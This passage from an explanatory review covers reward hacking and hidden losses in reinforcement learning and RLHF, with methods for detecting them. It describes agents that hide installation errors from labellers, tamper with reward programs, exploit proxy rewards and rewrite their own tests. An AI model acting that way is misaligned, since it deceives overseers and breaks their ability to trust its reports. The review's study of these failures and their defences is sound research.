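It is hard to know in advance whether a model meets the condition. He and colleagues propose measuring how many steps of majority-vote training a model completes before collapsing. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The researchers describe the test as needing no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which can't be measured without correct answers. A developer with even a small labelled sample could compare the accuracy of majority and single answers before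 training. One comparison wouldn't be enough for a long run, because a majority that is right at the start can become wrong later.

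## Estimation error and the failure of proxy objectives

Hidden losses resemble a familiar problem from economics and management, in which people reward a measurable target, called a proxy objective, and it stops tracking what they want. The two problems overlap, but a hidden loss can occur without optimisation causing it, and a proxy can fail even when it is measured exactly. This difference determines which repair will work.

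### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four variants:

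- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error in the proxy.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The proxy may have been a simplification that worked only for ordinary cases, or the world may behave differently there.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who alters test scores.
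- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, takes advantage of the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Most of the mechanisms behind hidden losses fit one of these variants, but two of them fit none.

| Mechanism | Closest variant | Effect on true return |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian errors in a reward model | Regressional | Still rises, by less than predicted |
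| Maximisation bias in Q-learning | Regressional | Falls if the errors change which action ranks highest |
| Independent errors with very long tails | Regressional | Can lose all its gains |
| Reward model, critic or world model used far from its training data | Extremal | Often falls |
| Self-verifier that drifts towards approving everything | Causal | Falls |
| Agent that deliberately manipulates its evaluator | Adversarial | Can fall without limit |
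| Majority vote that is wrong from the start | None: there was no useful relationship to break | Falls |
| Damage to a policy after its critic has stopped learning | None: nobody optimised the estimate | Falls |

A Goodhart effect can occur without a hidden loss, as in the Gaussian case, and the damaged policy shows that the reverse is also possible.

The regressional variant is the most disputed. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about it, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental variant because any inexact measure produces it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of their own environment, calls it the easiest to handle because Bayes' rule corrects the forecast. The last two claims are compatible when errors are Gaussian,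 because the gap between score and goal is then unavoidable but doesn't change which option is best to choose. They are harder to reconcile when errors are long-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when score and goal become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, and they derive this result from a score that is just the goal plus independent noise.

The causal variant can also be mild. Gao and colleagues consider a reward model that learns to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. Optimisation then produces longer answers that are no more informative, and in their experiments this effect would look much like independent noise. They did not expect to see the adversarial variant, because their 2022 models weren't capable of it, but they warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of it.

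### When a proxy can never hide a loss

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would need to be like for optimisation to be safe whatever path training took. They call a proxy hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy is unhackable if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Such a switch is a hidden loss, so hidden losses cannot occur with an unhackable proxy.

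One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, because leaving out the kitchen can give two unequal plans the same score but never reverses their order.

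The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5, while the second has a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant across policies. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there (with later visits discounted). Both returns are therefore linear in these frequencies. Unless they increase in the same direction or one is constant, some change in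 the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and a policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also requires the set of policies to contain some policy together with every small variation on it. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, because every such set has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

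The theorem applies to a reward model, whose scores add up to Ĵ, but not directly to a critic, because the critic's predicted return from the starting states is not a sum of fixed rewards over the policy's trajectories.

The theorem also doesn't show that modest optimisation is dangerous. As with the similar theorem about world models, the two policies might differ very little, or training might never reach them. The definition even counts pairs that pose no practical threat, such as those where an obscure policy has a low proxy score and an enormous true return. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn a policy that solves climate change.

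A reward model with a low average error is almost certainly hackable, but the earlier bound based on density ratios shows that a clear rise in its scores still reflects a real improvement as long as no answer has become much more likely. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about safe optimization goes further than their theorem, and they concede elsewhere that their strict definition weakens the conclusion.

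### Errors that are harmless or helpful

Some errors in a reward even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. In their simplest setting, training changes the logit of an answer y (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where r(y) is the answer's reward and V is the policy's current average reward. Probability appears as a factor, so a common answer of middling quality can grow much faster than a rare excellent one.

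In one simulation, the best answer earns a reward of 1, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. Suppose the policy starts with probability 0.01 on the best answer, 0.2 on the mediocre one and 0.01 on each of 79 poor ones. The expected reward V is then −0.62. The best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre answer gains most of the probability, and the probability of the best answer falls at first. Later, V approaches 0.8, so the best answer's logit grows at a rate of only about 0.2 times a tiny probability.

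Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. V is then −0.98, the mediocre answer's logit shrinks slightly, and only the best answer's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

This helpful reward is hackable because the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. A policy that always gives the mediocre answer has a true return of 0.8 and a proxy return of −1, while a policy that gives the best answer 10% of the time and a poor one otherwise has a return of −0.8 on both. Whether this misranking causes a loss depends on where training starts.

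They also identify two types of error that are usually harmless. One is a wrong reward that is still below the policy's initial average, since training generally moves away from such answers anyway (unless the answer was the best one). The other is a wrong reward for an answer the initial policy almost never gives. This second guarantee holds only if the answer's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, so it is of little use for long runs. It is consistent with the earlier two-region example, in which a region with 0.1% of the probability took over the policy, because 0.1% is far above the threshold. With features of length 1 and the largest possible reward error, keeping the effect on the policy below 1% requires a starting probability of at most 1 in 2.2 million for one unit of training time, and about 1 in 49 billion for two.

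The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a language model. The theorem about mediocre answers also assumes that answers share no features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, moving the policy towards it can help. The practical evidence is mixed. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach both, but in some other cases the opposite happened.

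An adjusted version of the usual accuracy measure doesn't count a misranking as an error when the reward model scores every rejected answer below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models, this version typically predicted the gain from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is still hard to tell which errors are harmless.

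### Three faults with different cures

For diagnosis, it helps to split the reward model's error by its source. Write L for the return implied by the labellers' actual judgements, and T for the return they would assign, by the same criteria, if they saw everything relevant. On a common scale,

Ĵ − J = (Ĵ − L) + (L − T) + (T − J).

In the earlier example, where Ĵ was 12 and J was 6, suppose L is 10 and T is 7. Of the 6-point gap between Ĵ and J, 2 points come from the network mispredicting its labellers, 3 from the labellers misjudging what they see, and 1 from criteria that omit something the designers value.

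More comparisons can remove the 2 points if they cover what the policy now does. They can't remove the other 4, because a network that fits the labellers perfectly still has Ĵ = L = 10. Removing 3 of those 4 requires giving labellers better information, such as access to the agent's files or time to check its references. Neither remedy removes the last point. If labellers are told to judge only whether an answer is helpful, and the company also cares whether it is legal, someone has to change the instructions.

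Omissions from a proxy can do serious harm even when it covers most of what matters. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that depend on only some of the features people value. If the features compete for resources and have diminishing returns, optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.

### Labellers who see only part of the behaviour

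*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when labellers misjudge what they see. In their model, a labeller sees only an observation of each episode, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and compares episodes by their expected return under that belief. Standard training treats these comparisons as if the labeller had seen the whole episode. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns a reward for how good each episode looks to the labeller, and the optimal policy under that reward is the one whose episodes look best.

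In one example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and can redirect error messages to keep them out of the log. All the numbers here are made up. A working installation is worth 4, skipping the installation 0, a failure with a visible error −3, and a failure with a hidden error −4 because it is harder to repair. Installation succeeds half the time, and success always shows in the log. When the log is empty, the labeller thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it skipped the task, and so values an empty log at −1.

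| What the agent does | True return | Return as it looks to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1 |

Training on these judgements teaches the agent to hide errors unless the labeller's suspicion rises above 75%. In simulations of their own version, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour switched exactly at the threshold their formula predicted.

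Making the labeller more suspicious does not fully solve the problem. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the labeller is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is then to skip the task, which has a true return of 0, but the labeller estimates its return at −3.6. The labeller correctly estimates the return of installing openly at −2.3, so to avoid suspicion the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail.

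Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the truly best one. E⁺ is the average amount by which the labeller overestimates a policy's episodes, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the labeller underestimates them. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher E⁺ than the truly best policy and looks better to the labeller. It shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ than the truly best policy and a worse true return. Lang and colleagues prove that the best-looking policy must show at least one of these failures if labellers' observations are a fixed function of what happened, the best-looking policy has a worse true return than the truly best policy, and the truly best policy looks worse than the best-looking one.

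The proof is short. The return as it looks to the labeller is

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that maximizes J_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy that maximizes J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher, which means that it has a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

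A switch from the truly best policy to the one that looks best is therefore a hidden loss. But training rarely starts from the truly best policy, and the theorem doesn't imply that a lightly trained agent ends up worse than it began. The theorem also doesn't require the agent to intend anything. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explains that the definition deliberately ignores the agent's internal reasoning. An agent can learn to mislead the labeller by trial and error if doing so earns higher ratings. Emmons compares deceptive inflation to a child who sweeps dirt under the couch, and overjustification to one who keeps carrying a broom past the television so that the parents will see it.

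Developers could try to correct for what labellers can't see by modelling the labellers' beliefs. In four small tests, this produced the truly best policy three times and standard training never did, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But even a perfect model of the labeller can't distinguish some cases. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so comparing logs gives only an average value for the two cases.

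### A correct reward and a corrupted one

When an agent picks the actions its critic rates highest, it is optimising a proxy for its own return, and the resulting maximisation bias is a regressional Goodhart effect. If the reward is correct, an overestimating critic fits none of the three faults, because there are no labellers to make mistakes and the target omits nothing. This is the clearest case of pure estimation error, and new experience can correct it, except in offline training.

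Reward tampering is nearly the opposite case. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. An agent tampers if it interferes with the process that produces this number. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for each diamond it brings to a goal area. It could collect three diamonds, or it could rewrite the reward program to give 100 points without any diamonds. A critic that predicts 100 for the second plan is accurate about the observed reward, but the true return is zero.

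Better data wouldn't help, since the reward program was correct before the agent changed it, and an agent that controls the feedback can corrupt new labels too. Everitt and colleagues propose redesigning the agent so that it gains nothing by tampering. If the agent evaluates its plans with the current reward program, a future in which it rewrites the program contains no diamonds and scores 0. This doesn't stop an agent from feeding an intact program false input, for instance by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. They address that problem with a second design principle, but neither principle corrects a badly chosen reward.

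Everitt and colleagues exclude ordinary "gaming" of a reward from their definition of tampering, while Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They point out that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering if its effects were visible in the state. The boundary between gaming and tampering is therefore blurry in theory, but it still helps developers decide whether to collect more labels or restrict what the agent can modify.

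### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy reward that did not depend on its answers. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, standardised each count and added them with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50%, which is chance, to 7.2%.

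The model had mostly stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, which accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but this is based on only about 35 answers.

The true reward they tracked was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, and it stayed near zero throughout. Calculated this way from the test results, the reward fell from 0.10 (50% right minus 40% wrong) to about 0.035, a far smaller loss than the drop in accuracy suggests. If a wrong answer scored −2 instead, the trained model would have improved, from −0.3 to about 0. Whether there was a hidden loss, and how large it was, therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

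The cause of the missing answers is also uncertain. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The reward kept increasing with length past that limit, and average length rose from 136 tokens to about 250. The model may have learned to avoid giving an answer, or the limit may have cut its answers off. Sahoo and Shenk say a test with a higher limit would settle this. They ran only one training seed.

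In either case, the formula counted words and citations as designed, so this was not estimation error. More data would not have made the counts a better guide to the law. The proposed reward changes all alter the target, for instance by adding a term for correctness, penalising missing answers, or counting only citations that a case database confirms. The correctness term would need a weight of more than about 2, since a bare "Answer: Yes" scores −1.1 on the existing formula and the trained model's responses averaged about 1.0.

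The same behaviour could have come from a different fault. A reward model trained on lawyers' preferences might have learned to count citations because the lawyers' favourite answers had many, and comparisons that included long non-answers would have fixed this. Or the lawyers themselves might have skimmed the responses and been impressed by the citations, and would have needed time to check them. The agent's behaviour alone doesn't identify the fault, but showing the lawyers the responses, first as usual and then with the citations checked, would help considerably.

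### One structural problem or several

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) think such distinctions miss the main point. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, they attribute all reward hacking to what they call proxy compression. A reward reduces the many dimensions of human aims to one, so very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication, must receive the same score. Optimisation then finds whichever is easiest to produce. When developers update the evaluator, it and the policy adapt to each other and may end up with the same blind spots. On this view, wordiness, flattery, fabricated reasoning and coding agents that rewrite their own tests are successive stages of one process, which gets worse as models become more capable.

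Leike and colleagues were more hopeful in 2018. They argued that with the right data and a reward model that generalises correctly, the whole class of problems caused by misspecified rewards should disappear. They reasoned that if any acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function makes only acceptable behaviour optimal. However, that function may not be learnable. Their plan assumes that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. They acknowledged that the plan might fail.

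The best evidence that fresh labels can fix a reward predictor's errors comes from Atari games, where they corrected the exploits. A program produced those labels from the true game score, so the labeller had complete information and the target included everything that mattered. The experiment therefore shows that fresh labels can correct estimation error when it is the only fault. Lang and colleagues show, however, that no number of comparisons is enough to fix the predictor when labellers can't see what matters.

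The structural view explains why new failures keep appearing, but it doesn't help much in choosing a fix. "Compression" covers both an undertrained network and a missing criterion, and more labels will improve only the first. Wang and colleagues themselves sort remedies by whether they make the reward richer, restrain optimisation or update the evaluator. Their hypothesis also does not cover a critic that goes out of date when a developer compresses the policy, because nothing was optimising for the critic's estimate.

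Estimation error is better treated as a separate problem from the failure of proxy objectives, with its own remedy, which is to collect new labels. The remedy is temporary because further training moves the policy beyond the behaviour those labels cover. Repeated labelling reduced overoptimisation in language models but didn't eliminate it.

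## Detecting and limiting a hidden loss

Methods for detecting or limiting a hidden loss add different kinds of information to the learned estimate. The most reliable kind is a new measurement of the true return. Old labels, disagreement between models and a model's internal activity take less effort to use, but each can reveal only part of the overestimation gap.

Adding up prediction errors shows how much of the gap comes from the critic. It is harder to detect the reward model's errors in predicting its labellers' judgments, the labellers' own mistakes, and omissions from their criteria.

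| Method | Added information | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | New measurements of the true return | All of them, if the evaluation covers what matters |
| Reweighting old comparisons | How likely each answer is under the old and new policies | The reward model's errors in predicting its labellers |
| Several reward models | Disagreement between the models | The same errors, where the models differ |
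| Distance from the starting answers | What ordinary answers look like inside a reward model | None directly, only that the policy has changed |
| Screening updates | Early data free of exploits | Faults in rewards that arrive later |

### Outside evaluation

Outside evaluation measures the policy on tasks, or with judges, that played no part in training. Its main limits are cost and noise. Suppose a developer runs n episodes of an earlier policy and n of the current one, and raises an alarm if the average return has fallen by more than chance would explain. If returns have a standard deviation of σ and the true return has fallen by Δ, the developer needs about

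n = 2(1.645 + 0.842)² · σ²/Δ² ≈ 12.4 · (σ/Δ)².

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of Δ. With σ = 10, detecting a fall from 10 to 6 requires about 78 episodes of each policy, and detecting a fall from 10 to 9 requires about 1,240. Starting both policies from the same situations reduces the number needed, because differences between situations partly cancel. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, about 250 pairs are enough to detect the fall from 10 to 9.

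For a chatbot, people can compare the two policies' answers to the same prompts. By the same standards, detecting a drop in the new policy's win rate from 50% to 45% takes about 620 comparisons. If one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, a developer must read about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a disastrous one.

Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% risk at each of 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for companies that train many models on shared hardware. The system evaluates each model at intervals, stops training after two consecutive falls in the outside score, and keeps the best-scoring version.

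The rule was tested only on simulated jobs. In 60% of the simulated reinforcement learning runs, the outside score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then declined. In the other runs, it kept rising until the end of training, apart from noise.

| Rule for stopping a run | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped | Stopped runs that were declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside score falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
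| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Training is 65% complete | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

The last rule stops every reinforcement learning run, so its false-alarm rate would be 100% if all the healthy runs used reinforcement learning. Its actual rate of 64.5% implies that the healthy runs include other types of fine-tuning, which the rule does not stop. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs, the false-alarm rate for two consecutive falls works out at about 2.3%, which is still low.

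Training loss did badly partly because the simulator makes it level off at the same stage in declining and healthy runs. The simulated healthy runs are also unusually easy to recognise because they keep improving, whereas a real run may level off. If a run's true quality is flat and the errors in its scores are independent, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order, and the chance of a false alarm over six evaluations is just over half. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but a developer who took the alarm as proof of a decline would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on records of real training.

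The results in the table come from evaluating each run after every 15% of its training. If a run peaks at 60%, its two falls appear at 75% and 90%, when little training is left, so the rule saved only 9.9% of the planned computing time. Evaluating every 5% saved 24.1%, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1% because it left hardly any time for two falls after the peak. Since the system has kept the best version, late detection mostly wastes computing time.

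Noise in the scores matters more. When each score had a standard error of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05 it missed 11% of the declining runs and stopped 7% of the healthy ones, and at 0.12 it missed 30% of the declining runs. If the score is the share of questions a model answers correctly and is near one half, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 questions, and reaching 0.01 takes 2,500.

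An outside evaluation can also become a proxy when it is used to choose between versions. If six versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.05, the highest score overstates the chosen version's quality by about 0.06 on average, an instance of the optimizer's curse. Testing that version again on fresh questions removes this bias. More questions of the same kind don't help if the test omits something important, such as whether the citations in an answer are real.

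### Reweighting old comparisons

When new labels are too expensive, developers can get more out of the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues do this by retraining the reward model with importance weights, as mentioned earlier. The weight on a comparison between two answers, y₁ and y₂, is

w = [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] × [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)].

Training alternates between improving the policy and retraining the reward model, and the retraining puts more weight on comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This method requires no new answers or labels, but the developer must know the probability the starting policy gave each answer in the dataset.

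In the earlier two-region example, the reward model badly overrates the rare answers in region B. If the policy now gives half its answers in that region, a comparison between two region A answers gets a weight of about 0.25, and a comparison between one answer from each region gets about 250. In a set of 6,800 comparisons, the 14 or so mixed ones account for two thirds of the total weight, so getting them wrong now adds substantially to the reward model's training loss. But the correction depends on those 14 comparisons. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the weighted dataset is equivalent to only about 31 equally weighted comparisons.

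Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the retrained model's excess error. The bound is proportional to the largest weight, and its random-sampling part shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a doubling of the largest weight takes four times as much data.

In the language-model experiments, the weights were raised to the power 0.001 to limit their size. This turns a weight of 250 into 1.006. If a policy made every token in a pair of 106-token answers 10% more likely, the raw weight would be about 600 million, but the transformed weight would be only 1.02.

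The method still outperformed ordinary PPO. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold model to compare its summaries with reference summaries. Over three seeds, the win rate averaged 73.6% after three rounds of the method and 62.9% after PPO. When a small GPT-4.1 model supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rates were 70.4% and 57.0%. On chatbot prompts, the improvement was only about 3 points. Retraining the reward model lengthened the process from 549 to 653 minutes.

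It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the weights, because Ackermann and colleagues also measure the KL penalty in each round from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Single runs seem to vary by about as much as the remaining 4.2 points. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0% and 74.3%, and there is no obvious reason for the middle value to be worse. There is better evidence that the weights help in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers did not flatten the weights. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

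Reweighting reduces only the reward model's error in predicting its labellers' judgments. If the labellers misjudged the answers that the policy now favours, reweighting gives those mistakes more weight. It also cannot supply examples of an exploit if the old comparisons contain none.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model after every policy update, also without new labels. Their reward model takes both the policy's internal activations and the text of its answers as input. For each prompt, it trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest, treating the higher-scored one as preferred. Win rates rose by 5 to 8 points on a chatbot test and by about 6 points on summaries.

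This may help a roughly correct reward model stay accurate as the policy changes, but it adds no information about which answers are really better. In the two-region example, the reward model would label a region B answer as better than a region A answer, and the update would reinforce the error.

### Several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five and tested two cautious ways of combining their scores. One takes the lowest score. The other takes

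mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. The table shows three made-up cases with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | The five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Exploit that fools some models | 6, 5, 1, 0, −2 | 2.0 | −2 | −2.6 |
| Exploit that fools all models | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 5.48 |

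A plain average prefers both exploits to the good answer. The two cautious scores reject the exploit that fools only some of the models.

In early experiments, Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, and in some cases they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither cautious score led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, groups of reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

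With PPO, the cautious scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

One objection is that reward models trained alike will make the same mistakes. The five models in each group shared a pretrained network and comparisons, and differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues reason that the lowest score is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overestimate the answer. Even if each model independently overestimated half of all bad answers, all five would overestimate about 3% of them, and shared errors would increase that fraction. Optimisation would favour the answers that all five overestimate.

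In the offline Hopper experiments described earlier, even the lowest of 20 critics' forecasts was thousands of points too high. For reward models, Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

Newer work also suggests that a better single reward model can beat a group. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared policies trained on the lowest score from a group of reward models with policies trained on one reward model designed to discard irrelevant features. Across four language models, GPT-4 preferred the single model's policy in 36% to 56% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and the group's policy in 16% to 22%, with the rest tied. This weakens the case for training several similar models, although it doesn't measure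 how many errors the group members share.

Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal the reward model's errors only where the members' errors differ, so it can't reveal labellers' mistakes that all the members have learned. As with Conservative Q-Learning, the cautious scores may also undervalue a good answer just because it is unfamiliar.

### Distance from the starting answers

The single model in that comparison also offers a way to detect unusual answers without labels. An encoder turns each answer into a short list of numbers and adds random noise, and a second network computes the score from that list alone. Training penalises wrong predictions of preferences, as usual, but also penalises lists that carry a lot of information about the text. This pushes the encoder to keep only what helps predict preferences.

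Miao and colleagues use the lists to look for reward hacking in four steps:

1. Encode a large set of the starting policy's answers, and calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their lists.
2. For the list s of each new answer, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Calculate how often an answer from the starting policy would be at least this far from the mean. If the lists are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability directly.
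4. Count the share of new answers for which this probability is below 1%.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an answer is from the mean, relative to the ordinary variation in that direction. Suppose the lists contain two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 2 in the first number has d² = 4, and 14% of ordinary answers are at least as unusual. An answer that differs by 0.5 in the second number has d² = 25, which an ordinary answer would reach about four times in a million. Euclidean distance would rank the first answer as more unusual.

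In tests with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, answers that GPT-4 classified as reward hacking had much larger distances than other answers. When the policy was trained against a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 also judged that the policy was getting worse late in these runs.

Miao and colleagues suggest using the share of outliers to choose training settings and to stop runs early. A developer would track this share during training and, when it rises clearly above its starting level, stop and return to an earlier version of the policy. This takes computing time but no labels. With 500 answers per check and a starting level of 1%, there would be about five outliers on average, with a standard deviation of just over two, so 15 would be a clear warning. The starting level may not be exactly 1%, because the researchers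 filter the reference answers to bring their distribution closer to normal. Measuring it on a separate set of the starting policy's answers is safer.

They also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward during training, in place of the usual KL penalty. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the distance penalty in 57% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and the one trained with the KL penalty in 13%. The margin was smaller on harmlessness prompts, 30% to 24%.

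The statistic measures how unusual the answers have become, not whether they are worse. A policy that learned to give much better answers could also produce outliers, and the distance penalty would discourage them. Conversely, if a flaw was already common in the starting policy's answers, answers with that flaw lie close to the mean, so the policy can repeat it far more often without producing outliers.

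The bottleneck can also remove the evidence of an exploit. If labellers reward citations without checking them, knowing whether a citation is real doesn't help predict their preferences. Training then doesn't push the encoder to keep that information, so an answer with invented citations may be encoded just like one with real citations. The published tests would probably miss this failure because they used GPT-4 to check for known problems such as excessive caution, repetition and irrelevant answers.

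The method also depends on a bottleneck reward model, because outliers in the internal activity of a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. A developer can still train the policy against a standard model and use the bottleneck model only as a monitor.

### Screening updates

All these methods treat the learned estimate as the possible source of error, whereas *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses it as a safeguard. In the paper's tests, the reward the agent receives is faulty in some situations, while a reward model trained on earlier, clean experience still reflects the intended task.

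The method checks each new experience, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, before the agent learns from it:

1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicts, the agent accepts the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
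3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the present reward model and critic, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It accepts the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other.

In one test, the agent earns a point for moving a box up and loses a point for moving it down, but a faulty cell gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. The easiest way to keep pressing it also pushes the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from the 5 points keeps returning to the cell. The current reward model has not been trained on that reward, so it gives the copy a low score for moving the box down, and the method rejects the experience.

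The copies need many training steps. A variant that compared the policy before and after a single step did not reliably prevent the exploit, because by the time one step changes the agent's behaviour, the critic and the reward model have already learned to assign the exploit a high value.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. By the end of training, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the standard algorithms exploited the faults. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. In one grid world, a bucket makes every tomato look watered to the agent, and the method worked only because the researchers gave it a world model that the bucket didn't affect.

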